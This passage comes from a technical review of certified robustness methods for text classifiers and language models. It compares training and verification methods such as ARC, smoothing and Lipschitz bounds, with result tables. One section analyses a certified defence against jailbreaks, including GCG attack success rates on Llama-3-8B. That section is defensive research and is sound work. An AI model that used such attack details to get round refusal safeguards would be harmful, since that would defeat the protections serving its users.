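| Tree-LSTM: duplicate, synonyms | 17.9 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Tree-LSTM: delete, duplicate | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

ARC had the highest exhaustive accuracy in all nine rows, beating the next best method by 2.0 to 8.6 points. Most of these leads are larger than the Transformer's 1.5 points, and they are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all. The differences in certified accuracy are again much larger. In five rows, ARC certified the HotFlip-trained network on 0.0% of the test texts, although the network was actually robust on 29.0% to 68.7% of them.

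The methods rank differently by accuracy under the HotFlip attack than by exhaustive accuracy. For the Bi-LSTM with deletions and duplications, HotFlip training gave 79.1% accuracy under HotFlip, compared with 76.2% for ARC and 72.5% for normal training. But its exhaustive accuracy was 16.1 points below ARC's and 9.8 points below that of normal training. Training on HotFlip made the network more resistant to that attack but less robust to the rest of the perturbation space.

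ARC usually lowered accuracy on unperturbed text compared with normal training. Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 4.4 points for LSTMs and by 3.8 to 4.2 points for Tree-LSTMs. For Bi-LSTMs, the change ranged from a drop of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

The Tree-LSTMs also had the widest gaps between exhaustive and certified accuracy, up to 20.8 points. This may be partly because the certified loss had less weight in their training. Zhang and colleagues chose its final weight from between 0.05 and 0.10 for Tree-LSTMs, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the other networks, so training did much less to keep the boxes small. The boxes may also grow faster in a tree, where each merge combines two uncertain states.

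On the film-review rules, an LSTM trained with ARC had 82.3% normal, 74.2% certified and 77.1% exhaustive accuracy, compared with 79.6%, 34.5% and 72.9% for one trained with HotFlip. Here ARC was better even on unperturbed text. The HotFlip-trained network was easier to certify than those in the other experiments, perhaps because the phrase rules match only a few places in most sentences.

### The corrected LSTM figure

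The certified accuracy of 58.7% for the LSTM with duplications and synonyms comes from Zhang's 2024 correction of the duplication code. The figure in the 2021 paper was 55.4%. Normal, HotFlip and exhaustive accuracy were identical before and after the correction, which suggests that the network did not change. The 3.3-point gain, or about 60 sentences, would then come from the verifier alone.

This LSTM faced the same rules and budgets as the Transformer, so the two can be compared:

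| | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy, certified training | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Certified accuracy, certified training | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| Exhaustive accuracy, certified training | 72.7 | 64.0 |
| Exhaustive accuracy, HotFlip training | 71.2 | 62.0 |
| Exhaustive accuracy, normal training | 63.3 | 55.1 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Transformer may be more robust than the LSTM or easier to verify. The results support the first possibility. The Transformer's exhaustive accuracy was 8.7 points higher than the LSTM's after certified training and 8.2 points higher after normal training, so the advantage seems to come from the network and not from ARC-Tran. The verifier certified 89% of the sentences on which the Transformer was robust, compared with 92% for the LSTM, so the Transformer was not easier to verify by this measure.

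A possible reason is that duplicating a word affects the two networks differently. In attention, a second copy of a word increases that word's share of a weighted average and shifts the later words by one position. In an LSTM, the second copy passes through all the gates again and can change the memory less predictably. The experiments did not test this explanation.

### ARC and A3T

Zhang and colleagues tested A3T on convolutional networks, because it cannot handle recurrent ones, while the ARC results come from LSTMs. The last column below shows how much each method raised exhaustive accuracy over normal training of the same kind of network:

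| Rules | Method | Normal | Exhaustive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, synonyms | A3T with HotFlip | 80.2 | 70.2 | 5.8 |
| Delete, synonyms | A3T with enumeration | 79.9 | 71.2 | 6.8 |
| Delete, synonyms | ARC | 82.5 | 77.0 | 8.1 |
| Duplicate, synonyms | A3T with HotFlip | 79.9 | 57.7 | 9.8 |
| Duplicate, synonyms | A3T with enumeration | 79.0 | 62.7 | 14.8 |
| Duplicate, synonyms | ARC | 80.2 | 64.0 | 8.9 |

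In the ARC paper, Zhang and colleagues report that ARC's exhaustive accuracy is 6.8 and 6.3 points higher than that of the HotFlip version of A3T. It is 5.8 and 1.3 points higher than that of the stronger version, which enumerates the deletions or duplications.

The choice of network accounts for much of the remaining difference. With normal training, the LSTM was ahead of the convolutional network by 4.5 points on deletions and synonyms, and by 7.2 points on duplications and synonyms. On the duplication rules, A3T with enumeration improved the convolutional network by 14.8 points, and ARC improved the LSTM by 8.9. A weaker network is easier to improve, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better there. ARC's clear advantage is that it provides certificates, which A3T cannot do for these perturbation spaces.

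The comparison leaves out deletions combined with duplications. A3T can abstract neither rule, so it would amount to ordinary HotFlip training.

### Hybrids of ARC and A3T

A fairer test uses the same LSTM throughout. Zhang and colleagues divided the rules as in A3T, but used ARC to compute the bounds, so that they could abstract deletions and duplications as well as synonyms. During training, one hybrid enumerated the synonym substitutions and bounded the effect of the other rule. The other hybrid enumerated the deletions or duplications and bounded the effect of the synonyms. With Zhang's 2024 corrections, the results in percent were:

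| Rules | Bounded during training | Normal | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, synonyms | deletions only | 83.2 | 15.1 | 68.6 |
| Delete, synonyms | synonyms only | 81.4 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| Delete, synonyms | both (ARC) | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplicate, synonyms | duplications only | 82.6 | 16.8 | 66.7 |
| Duplicate, synonyms | synonyms only | 83.0 | 54.2 | 65.4 |
| Duplicate, synonyms | both (ARC) | 80.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |

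For duplications and synonyms, both hybrids were more robust than ARC and more accurate on unperturbed text. The hybrid that bounded only the duplications had the highest exhaustive accuracy, 2.7 points above ARC. The methods ranked the same at other test budgets. With one use of each rule, this hybrid reached 71.4% and ARC 67.3%, and with three uses they reached 64.9% and 61.9%.

For deletions and synonyms, however, ARC was the most robust of the three. Bounding only the deletions gave an exhaustive accuracy of 68.6%, slightly below the 68.9% of normal training. Certified training on the full perturbation space is therefore not always the best way to make a network robust, even with the same network and verifier.

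Training with ARC gives the highest certified accuracy in both cases. Most of that benefit comes from bounding the synonyms. Certified accuracy stayed below 17% when training only enumerated them, probably because enumeration lowers the loss on real texts without shrinking the boxes around words and their synonyms, which ARC must use when it certifies the finished network.

### Training against substitutions only

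Most earlier certified methods for text handled only substitutions. In Jia and colleagues' original experiments, an attacker could replace every word of an IMDB review. Accuracy on adversarially chosen substitutions was 75% with certified training, 35% with random augmentation and 8% with normal training. On SNLI, where the sentences are shorter and the perturbation spaces smaller, the figures were 75%, 71% and 41%, so the advantage of certified training over random augmentation was 4 points, compared with 40 on IMDB.

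Zhang and colleagues call this method CertSub and compared it with ARC and ASCC on IMDB, using Bi-LSTMs. ARC was used as the verifier for all three, and the accuracies in percent were:

| Substitutions | Training | Normal | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CertSub | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 |
| 1 | ARC | 87.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| 2 | CertSub | 76.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
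| 2 | ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| 2 | ARC | 86.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

ARC beat CertSub on every measure, but the two methods trained for different numbers of word substitutions. ARC trained one network for a single substitution and another for two, matching the test. CertSub trained one network for any number of substitutions, a much harder requirement that covered many combinations absent from the test. The results show that knowing the number of substitutions in advance is valuable, but not which network would do better if an attacker could change ten words.

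ASCC also trained for any number of substitutions. ARC could not certify the ASCC network on any of the reviews, but with two substitutions that network had the highest exhaustive accuracy, 80.8% against 78.2% for the ARC network. Its exhaustive accuracy was only 2.0 points below its normal accuracy. The gap was 8.1 points for the ARC network, which had a higher normal accuracy. ASCC might have done even better in its usual form, which adjusts the word embeddings during training, but Zhang and colleagues kept them fixed.

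The ASCC network classifies more altered reviews correctly at two substitutions, but only the ARC network is useful with this verifier if someone needs a proof for each review.

For up to three substitutions on SST2, Zhang and colleagues compared an ARC-trained LSTM with the convolutional network of Huang and colleagues, taking the latter's results from the 2019 paper:

| Network | Normal | HotFlip | Certified | Exhaustive |
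|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 2019 method | 81.7 | 77.2 | 44.5 | 76.5 |
| LSTM, ARC | 83.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 77.9 |

The ARC paper's text gives the lead in exhaustive accuracy as 3.4 points, but the figures in its table differ by only 1.4 points. The lead in certified accuracy is 28.8 points. Here, too, the networks were about equally robust and differed mainly in how much each method's own verifier could prove. The synonym lists may also differ, since Xu and colleagues noted in 2020 that the list from the 2019 experiments did not appear to be public.

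### Certified Transformers before ARC-Tran

Xu and colleagues had already trained Transformers with certificates in 2020, using auto_LiRPA. Their Transformer had one layer, four attention heads and a hidden size of 64. They simplified layer normalisation as Shi and colleagues had done, and cut every text to at most 32 tokens. For a training budget of six synonym substitutions, the averages and standard deviations over five runs on SST2 were:

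| Network | Training | Normal | Certified, six substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | IBP | 78.4 ± 0.3 | 76.6 ± 0.3 |
| Transformer | IBP+Backward | 78.5 ± 0.1 | 77.4 ± 0.2 |
| LSTM | IBP | 79.8 ± 1.1 | 76.2 ± 1.7 |
| LSTM | IBP+Backward | 79.4 ± 1.5 | 76.6 ± 1.4 |

IBP+Backward gave the Transformer a small advantage of 0.8 points in certified accuracy. For the LSTM, the difference of 0.4 points is well within the variation between runs.

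The best Transformer's certified accuracy was only 1.1 points below its normal accuracy. Exhaustive accuracy lies between these two figures, so it must be about 78%, though nobody enumerated the perturbed texts to measure it. Another training method could hardly improve on this without also being more accurate on the original sentences.

ARC-Tran's Transformer lost 14.4 points, from 79.2% to 64.8%, although it faced only two synonym substitutions. But it also had to withstand two duplications, so the drop does not show that ARC-Tran is the worse training method. Xu and colleagues allowed fewer and milder substitutions by limiting each word to eight neighbours and dropping any that made the sentence much less likely according to a language model. A direct comparison would require both methods to use the same synonym lists and no duplications.

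The certificates in the 2026 word substitution studies mentioned earlier, *S-GBT* and the one by Xie and Alanwar, do not cover insertions or deletions, so these studies do not establish how the methods rank under other rules.

### The same network under two verifiers

Certified accuracy measures a network and a verifier together. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with POPQORN, a 2019 verifier for recurrent networks. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), POPQORN uses planes to bound the interactions inside an LSTM.

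Zhang and colleagues ran both verifiers on the first 100 sentences of SST2, with up to three synonym substitutions. One LSTM came from ARC training and the other from normal training:

| Network | ARC certified | POPQORN certified | POPQORN crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-trained | 67% | 22% | 45% |
| Normally trained | 5% | 28% | 1% |

With ARC as the verifier, the network from certified training was far easier to certify than the normally trained one, but with POPQORN it was slightly harder. These results are consistent, because a failure to certify a network does not show that it is vulnerable.

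The crashes make POPQORN's figure for the ARC-trained network hard to interpret. If POPQORN had certified all 45 sentences on which it crashed, its result would have been 67%, the same as ARC's. Among the sentences on which it finished, it certified 40% for the ARC-trained network (22 of 55) and 28% for the normally trained one (28 of 99). The apparent reversal may therefore be due to the crashes. But crashes cannot explain POPQORN's advantage on the normally trained network, 28% against 5%, since it crashed there only once.

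POPQORN certified more than five times as many sentences as ARC, even though it had the harder task. It can only certify balls around embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a ball large enough to reach each word's most distant synonym, and such a ball also contains many points that correspond to no permitted word. POPQORN presumably did better because its planes preserve relationships that intervals lose.

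POPQORN's bounds were tighter than ARC's but took about 4,500 times as long to compute, at 12.7 minutes per sentence compared with 0.17 seconds. At that rate, POPQORN would take about 16 days on the full SST2 test set, and it would be far too slow to use in training.

The difference was even larger for the normally trained Transformer of Xu and colleagues. With one substitution allowed, linear relaxation certified it on most test sentences, while IBP certified it on almost none.

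### Is each method judged by its own verifier?

These results support the objection that the headline comparisons favor ARC and ARC-Tran, which train a network to have narrow intervals and then measure its certified accuracy with the same interval calculations. HotFlip and ASCC do not train for narrow intervals, so a certified accuracy of 0.0% for one of their networks may reflect the verifier more than the network. A tighter verifier might certify many more of the same texts, although the linear relaxation that worked well on Xu and colleagues' Transformer certified none for their normally trained LSTM.

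Exhaustive accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on the network's predictions on real texts. ARC's advantage is smaller by this measure. It scored higher than normal, random and HotFlip training for every recurrent network tested, and ARC-Tran scored slightly higher for the Transformer. However, ASCC beat ARC at two substitutions on IMDB, and both hybrids beat it on duplications with synonyms.

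Enumeration, however, works only for small perturbation spaces. Zhang and colleagues took the LSTM trained for two duplications and two synonym substitutions and raised both test budgets together. The accuracies in percent, computed before the 2024 correction to the verifier, were:

| Budget for each rule | Certified | Exhaustive | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
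| 3 | 49.5 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 45.0 | too many texts | 67.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | too many texts | 67.6 |

The attack and the verifier both become less informative as the budget grows. Between budgets of one and three, exhaustive accuracy fell by 5.4 points, while accuracy under HotFlip fell by only 2.3 points and certified accuracy fell by 14.2. At a budget of five, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 41.7% to 67.6%.

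Exhaustive accuracy does not capture the practical value of a certificate at such budgets. The ARC-trained network is provably right on every variant of 41.7% of the test sentences, even when a sentence has as many as 10¹⁰ variants. ARC certified the HotFlip-trained LSTM on 0.0% of the sentences at a budget of two, so at a budget of five the only information about its robustness would be an upper bound from an attack.

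## Can certificates be had for larger language models?

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the methods for certifying text models. The deterministic ones, including ARC and the Transformer verifiers described earlier, handled networks with roughly ten thousand to a million parameters, while large language models have billions.

### What stops bound propagation

Errors in the bounds grow with every layer. At the rate Shi and colleagues measured in small Transformers, the radius IBP can certify would be below 10⁻⁶⁰ for a 24-layer model. Casadio and colleagues note that interval methods typically fail to prove anything useful for networks with more than about ten layers. Certified training keeps the intervals narrow, but developers would have to apply it to a model with billions of parameters and accept lower accuracy.

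Layer normalisation makes the problem worse. It subtracts the mean from a vector's coordinates and divides them by their standard deviation. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, m + t and m − t, with t between 0.01 and 1. The standard deviation is t, so the normalised coordinates are always exactly 1 and −1. An interval verifier divides [0.01, 1] by [0.01, 1] and gets [0.01, 100] for the first coordinate. It can tighten this range because no normalised coordinate of a d-dimensional vector can exceed √(d − 1), but that limit is about 64 for a vector with 4,096 coordinates.

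Long inputs loosen the bounds on attention. With 1,000 scores in [0, 1], the separate upper bounds on the attention weights add up to 2.71, compared with 1.46 for the two scores in the earlier example. ARC-Tran's way of tracking insertions and deletions also loses most of its advantages after one attention layer.

Text written by a model has no single correct label. The model chooses one token at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. Certifying every choice separately would require the model to produce exactly the same words for every variant of a prompt, even where a different wording would be just as good. And if each of 100 choices had a statistical certificate with a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could reach 10%. It is easier to certify a yes-or-no property of the answer, such as whether the model refuses a request.

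### A vote over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly damaged copies of a text and returns the most common label, without computing bounds inside the network. If a small change to the text can only slightly alter the copies, it can only slightly alter the share of them that get each label.

Suppose we delete each token of a text x independently with probability p, and the model gives the remaining text the label y with probability μ. An attacker changes x into x̄. Let z be a sequence of tokens that appears in both x and x̄ in the same order, a the number of tokens in x outside z, and b the number in x̄ outside z. Deleting one token gives a = 1 and b = 0, inserting one gives a = 0 and b = 1, and substituting one gives a = b = 1.

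With probability pᵃ, random deletion removes all a extra tokens from x and leaves a random part of z. With probability pᵇ, it does the same for x̄. In both cases, what remains of z follows the same distribution, so the model returns y with the same probability q. The other copies of x can contribute at most 1 − pᵃ to μ, so:

μ ≤ pᵃ·q + 1 − pᵃ, and therefore q ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/pᵃ

For the altered text, we count only the copies that consist of a part of z:

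probability of y on x̄ ≥ pᵇ·(1 − (1 − μ)/pᵃ)

If the right-hand side is above 1/2, y still wins the vote. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the bounds are:

| Change to the text | a | b | Lower bound for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 1 | 0 | 0.944 |
| One insertion | 0 | 1 | 0.855 |
| One substitution | 1 | 1 | 0.850 |
| Five substitutions | 5 | 5 | 0.540 |
| Six substitutions | 6 | 6 | 0.481 |

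Substitutions are the worst case here, so the certificate covers any mixture of up to five edits. Smoothing with deletions alone can therefore certify against insertions and substitutions too.

The drawback is that the method must delete most of the text. The bound for five substitutions can exceed 1/2 only if p⁵ does, which requires deleting more than 87% of the tokens. A 200-word review would keep about 26 words, and a ten-word sentence only one or two. At p = 0.5, the method cannot certify even one substitution. A token that survives in at least half of the copies could remove y's majority if the model always changes its answer on seeing it. Any method that hides tokens at random and assumes nothing about the model has this limit.

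Nobody can compute μ exactly for a long text, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 970 of 1,000 copies get the label y, μ is at least about 0.96 with 95% confidence. The certificate is therefore statistical. It applies to the vote, not the underlying model, so a system that relies on it must run the model many times for every answer.

### SAFER, RS-Del, Text-CRS and AdaptDel

SAFER (2020), an early text version, replaces words at random with their synonyms instead of deleting them. A word and its synonym share many replacements, so the original and the altered text produce overlapping sets of copies. The certificate covers only word substitutions.

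On IMDB with two substitutions, SAFER scored 86.7% and ARC 79.6%, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. SAFER's certificate holds with high probability and applies to a vote over many runs of the network, whereas ARC's is certain and applies to a single run. Casadio and colleagues also list SAFER with a Transformer of about 10⁸ parameters and ARC with LSTMs of about 10⁵, so some of SAFER's lead may come from a stronger model. ARC's 79.6% is also well above the 71.0% certified accuracy of the ARC-trained Bi-LSTM described earlier, so the two ARC figures must come from different set-ups or measures.

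RS-Del (2023) introduced the deletion method derived above, which uses the same deletion rate for every text. Text-CRS, from about the same time, covers substitutions, insertions, deletions and reorderings by shifting and permuting word embeddings. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) object that certificates of this kind hold in embedding space and typically don't cover edit distance of any size.

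AdaptDel handles short texts by letting the deletion rate depend on the input. Long texts can remain recognisable after losing most of their tokens, but short ones need a lower rate. This complicates the proof because x and x̄ may have different lengths and therefore different rates. The same damaged copy can then be more likely for one text than for the other, by a factor that depends on how many tokens it keeps. Huang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the copies that vote for y are those that become least likely after the attack. If the rate depends only on length, the bound depends only on μ, the two lengths and the length of the shared sequence. The verifier can then check each possible number of deletions, insertions and substitutions without listing any texts.

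On four language tasks, AdaptDel and a version with calibrated rates increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of normal accuracy. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that increase corresponds to about five extra edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more. Five extra edits is a substantial gain for a method whose certificates often cover only a few edits.

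### Certificates that rest on an estimate

Other smoothing methods hide words behind a mask and keep the rest in place. They cover only substitutions, because the original and altered texts must have the same length. Suppose a copy shows s of the n words, and the attacker has changed d of them. The probability that at least one changed word is visible is:

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Copies that show none of the changed words are the same for both texts, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ. The winning label therefore stays the same if its lead over every other label exceeds 2Δ.

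*CluCERT* and *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) use a weaker condition, requiring a lead of more than 2γΔ, with γ between 0 and 1. In *CertMoE*, γ is the probability that the model gives a particular label when a changed word is visible. The attacker chooses the changed words, so only γ = 1 is safe for every model, but *CertMoE* estimates γ from samples.

The certificates depend heavily on that estimate of γ. The CertMoE experiments showed the model 80% of the words, so a single changed word was visible in 80% of copies. With γ = 1, the required lead would be 1.6, but a lead can never exceed 1, so the method could not have certified any text of two or more words. It issues certificates only when its estimate of γ is below 0.625.

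Wang and colleagues tested the certificates by attacking the texts within their certified regions. The models were mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They had between 14 and 42 billion parameters in total. CertMoE builds on existing smoothing methods such as RanMASK. It first tries to certify that the altered text will use only experts from a limited pool, then certifies the vote of the model restricted to that pool. On 100 texts from SST2, the results in percent were:

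| Model | RanMASK: certified | RanMASK: broken | With CertMoE: certified | With CertMoE: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 33.0 | 64 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 | 39.3 | 44 | 9.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94 | 36.2 | 38 | 0.0 |

"Certified" is the share of texts that received a certificate, and "broken" is the share of those certificates for which an attack found a counterexample. The permitted failure rate was 10%. In one case, replacing "poem" with "anthology" in "it is like a poem" broke a RanMASK certificate.

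Wang and colleagues attribute the broken certificates to the router, because a changed text may activate different experts and so run through a different network. This explanation seems incomplete. The standard smoothing argument requires only that identical copies get identical answers, which holds with or without a router. The estimate of γ is a more likely cause, but the experiments covered only mixture-of-experts models, so they cannot separate the two explanations. CertMoE works only with a well-chosen pool. On Qwen with 20% of the experts in the pool, attacks broke 6.3% of certificates, but with 40% to 80% they broke 41% to 48%, more than without CertMoE. Each certificate took 500 runs of the model, plus 100 for the prediction, and CertMoE roughly doubled the running time.

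CluCERT needs only query access to a model, so it could be tested on ChatGPT-3.5. The test used 1,000 altered copies of each input. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for RanMASK. CluCERT was also 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the hidden words.

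These radii have weaknesses beyond γ and are better read as measures of stability than as proofs. CluCERT first uses a language model to drop the less important words, and the radius counts changes to this shortened text, so an attacker who edits the original could influence which words remain. It then replaces each hidden word with a similar one. The replacement depends on the hidden word, but the proof assumes that two texts that differ only in hidden words produce the same copy.

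### Certifying a refusal

Cheng, Yang and colleagues applied smoothing to safety in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026). They avoid the problem of free text by reducing the model's answer to two labels, refusal and compliance. The system prompt and chat template stay fixed, and each copy shows the model only k of the N tokens in the user's message. The other tokens keep their positions, but later tokens cannot attend to them.

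The proof assumes that the attacker leaves the template alone and replaces up to r tokens of the message without changing its length. The threat model also mentions insertions and deletions, but the proof doesn't cover them because it compares the messages position by position. It therefore doesn't apply to an attack that appends a string to a harmful request. A certified decision to comply also doesn't guarantee that the answer is harmless.

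The theorem also contains an error. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives 2 − 2ρ, which equals 2Δ. With 70% of tokens visible and one token changed, ρ is 0.3. A lead of 0.5, with 75% of copies voting to refuse, would satisfy the theorem's condition. But a model that complies whenever the changed token is visible would comply on at least 70% of the altered copies, and the vote would flip.

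Cheng and colleagues report certified radii that do not follow from the proof. When the model sees 70% of the tokens, the proof's condition rules out any certificate, yet they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. Even when the model sees only 10%, the condition allows at most six changed tokens, while the reported median is 28.

The results against actual attacks do not depend on the theorem. The defence, which included fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct to recognise harmful requests from partial messages, reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%. GCG is an attack that uses gradients to find harmful token strings. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. The certification bounds required 100,000 samples, and the full set of certificates required about 450 GPU-hours.

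### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A certificate can also come from a limit on the network's sensitivity. Suppose one edit can change the margin between the correct label and any other by at most G. Then k edits can change it by at most kG, so a text with margin g keeps its label under fewer than g/G edits. If g is 4 and G is 1.5, the prediction survives any two edits. The smallest valid G is the network's Lipschitz constant. Computing a certificate takes one run of the network.

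*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives such a limit for character edits. Its method, LipsLev, covers insertions, deletions and substitutions of any character at any position. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of these edits that turns one into the other.

After the first layer, the network works with sequences of vectors, so LipsLev needs a distance for those as well. It finds the cheapest way to align two sequences. Dropping a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. Each layer can then increase this distance by a limited factor:

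- The embedding table turns one character edit into a distance of at most M(E), the larger of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings.
- A convolutional layer computes each output from a window of q neighbouring vectors, with one weight matrix per place in the window. An input vector takes each place in turn as the window slides, so the factor is at most the sum of the q matrix norms.
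- ReLU and the final sum over positions do not increase the distance.
- The output layer multiplies it by at most the norm of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

The product of these factors is a valid G.

In an ordinary network, this product is far too large. On SST2, one version of the network had 87.2% normal accuracy but a G of 129, and LipsLev certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its factor during training. This keeps G at or below 1, but normal accuracy fell to 66.6%. Penalising a large G in the loss worked less well, since the network either remained uncertifiable or gave nearly every text the same label.

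All the networks in the main comparison had a single convolutional layer. The researchers trained three per data set, using different norms. For the most accurate of the three, the results in percent were:

| Data | Normal | Exhaustive, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST2 | 70.0 | 48.8 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 0.7 |
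| Fake-News | 100.0 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 68.7 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

LipsLev beat IBP on AG News, tied on Fake-News (where the test used only 50 texts) and was far behind on IMDB. The comparison favours LipsLev, because the networks were trained with LipsLev's limits, not with IBP. IBP training was impractical here, since an AG News text can have up to 85,686 single-edit variants and IBP has to run every one through the early layers. That also made IBP slightly slower than testing every variant directly, which gives the exact answer.

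LipsLev's main advantage is speed. On AG News it took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 31.5 seconds for IBP. Across all the networks, it was about 1,100 to 165,000 times as fast, which is three to five orders of magnitude, somewhat less than the four to seven the paper states. It was also the only one of the three methods that could handle two edits.

Extending LipsLev to large language models would be difficult. Their tokenisers group characters into larger units, so changing one character can alter several tokens. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention that image researchers have modified Transformers to have a finite constant, but nobody has yet adapted this work to edit distance. Even on a one-layer network, accuracy on unperturbed text fell by about 20 points with LipsLev.

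### Verifying only the last part of the model

Another option is to leave the large model unverified and check only a small classifier that runs on its output. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach because existing verifiers could not handle even BERT, which has 110 million parameters. A frozen encoder, a pretrained Transformer whose weights no longer change, turns each sentence into one vector. In the later experiments, a two-layer classifier with about ten thousand parameters took 30 numbers per sentence as input.

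Complete verifiers such as Marabou can check whether a network this small gives the same label throughout a region of the embedding space. It is difficult to know which sentences the region contains, a problem Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Most points in the space are not the embedding of any sentence, and the encoder cannot be run backwards to find the sentences a region covers.

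To measure the gap, they generated new variants of the training sentences by adding typos, changing words and, for one data set, rephrasing. They then counted how many fell inside the regions. One data set contains questions about whether the speaker is a robot, and the other contains medical queries. The verifier here was ERAN, which is incomplete:

| Data | Regions | Verified (%) | New variants inside (%) |
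|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Cubes, each coordinate ± 0.005 | 88.7 | 1.95 |
| Robot | Cubes, each coordinate ± 0.05 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Robot | Boxes around word-level variants | 1.8 | 47.7 |
| Medical | Cubes, each coordinate ± 0.005 | 97.9 | 0.09 |
| Medical | Cubes, each coordinate ± 0.05 | 5.0 | 28.5 |
| Medical | Boxes around rephrased sentences | 50.1 | 28.7 |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but contained few new variants, only ten of 11,209 for the medical data. Boxes drawn around known variants of a sentence contained more new variants than cubes of similar volume, and Marabou verified a larger share of them, 11.7% for the robot data and 61.6% for the medical data. The last column includes variants in regions that failed verification, so the share of new variants with a proven label is lower than the column shows.

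A region can also contain sentences whose correct label is different. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question "are you one?" If the embedding of that result fell within a region verified for questions about whether the system is human, the certificate would guarantee that the sentence gets the wrong label.

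More fundamentally, nothing proves that an unseen variant will fall in the region. Checking one variant means running the encoder on it, and the small classifier could then label it directly. A full certificate for a perturbation space defined by programmed rules would still require either listing every text or bounding the encoder, which is too large to verify.

### Is the certificate part of training?

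None of the methods tested on models with billions of parameters minimises a verifier's bound during training. They differ in how closely training and certification are connected:

| Method | Largest model described here | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | about 10⁸ parameters | on randomly altered texts |
| AdaptDel | not tied to one size | certificate computed afterwards |
| CluCERT | ChatGPT-3.5 | none |
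| CertMoE | 42 billion parameters | none |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | fine-tuning on partly hidden messages |
| LipsLev | one convolutional layer | sensitivity limit built into the network |
| Casadio and colleagues | about 10⁴ parameters, on a frozen encoder | attacks within the regions |

LipsLev comes closest to certified training in the earlier sense. When G is at most 1, the margin determines the certified radius, so training that widens the margin also strengthens the certificate. Casadio and colleagues use search-based training and confine the attacks to the boxes they later verify.

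Lowering the average loss on damaged copies during training also raises the vote share on which a smoothing certificate depends, even though the objective doesn't include the worst-case loss. As shown earlier, a wrong label means a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the share of wrong votes is at most the average loss divided by ln 2. If the average loss for a text is 0.03, at most 4.3% of the votes are wrong, so μ is at least 0.957.

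Wang and colleagues suggest training the router in mixture-of-experts models to make stable choices, but they leave this to future work. The survey by Casadio and colleagues covers seven smoothing methods for text. Only one of them, from 2022, combined smoothing with IBP-based training, and its Transformer had about 10⁸ parameters.
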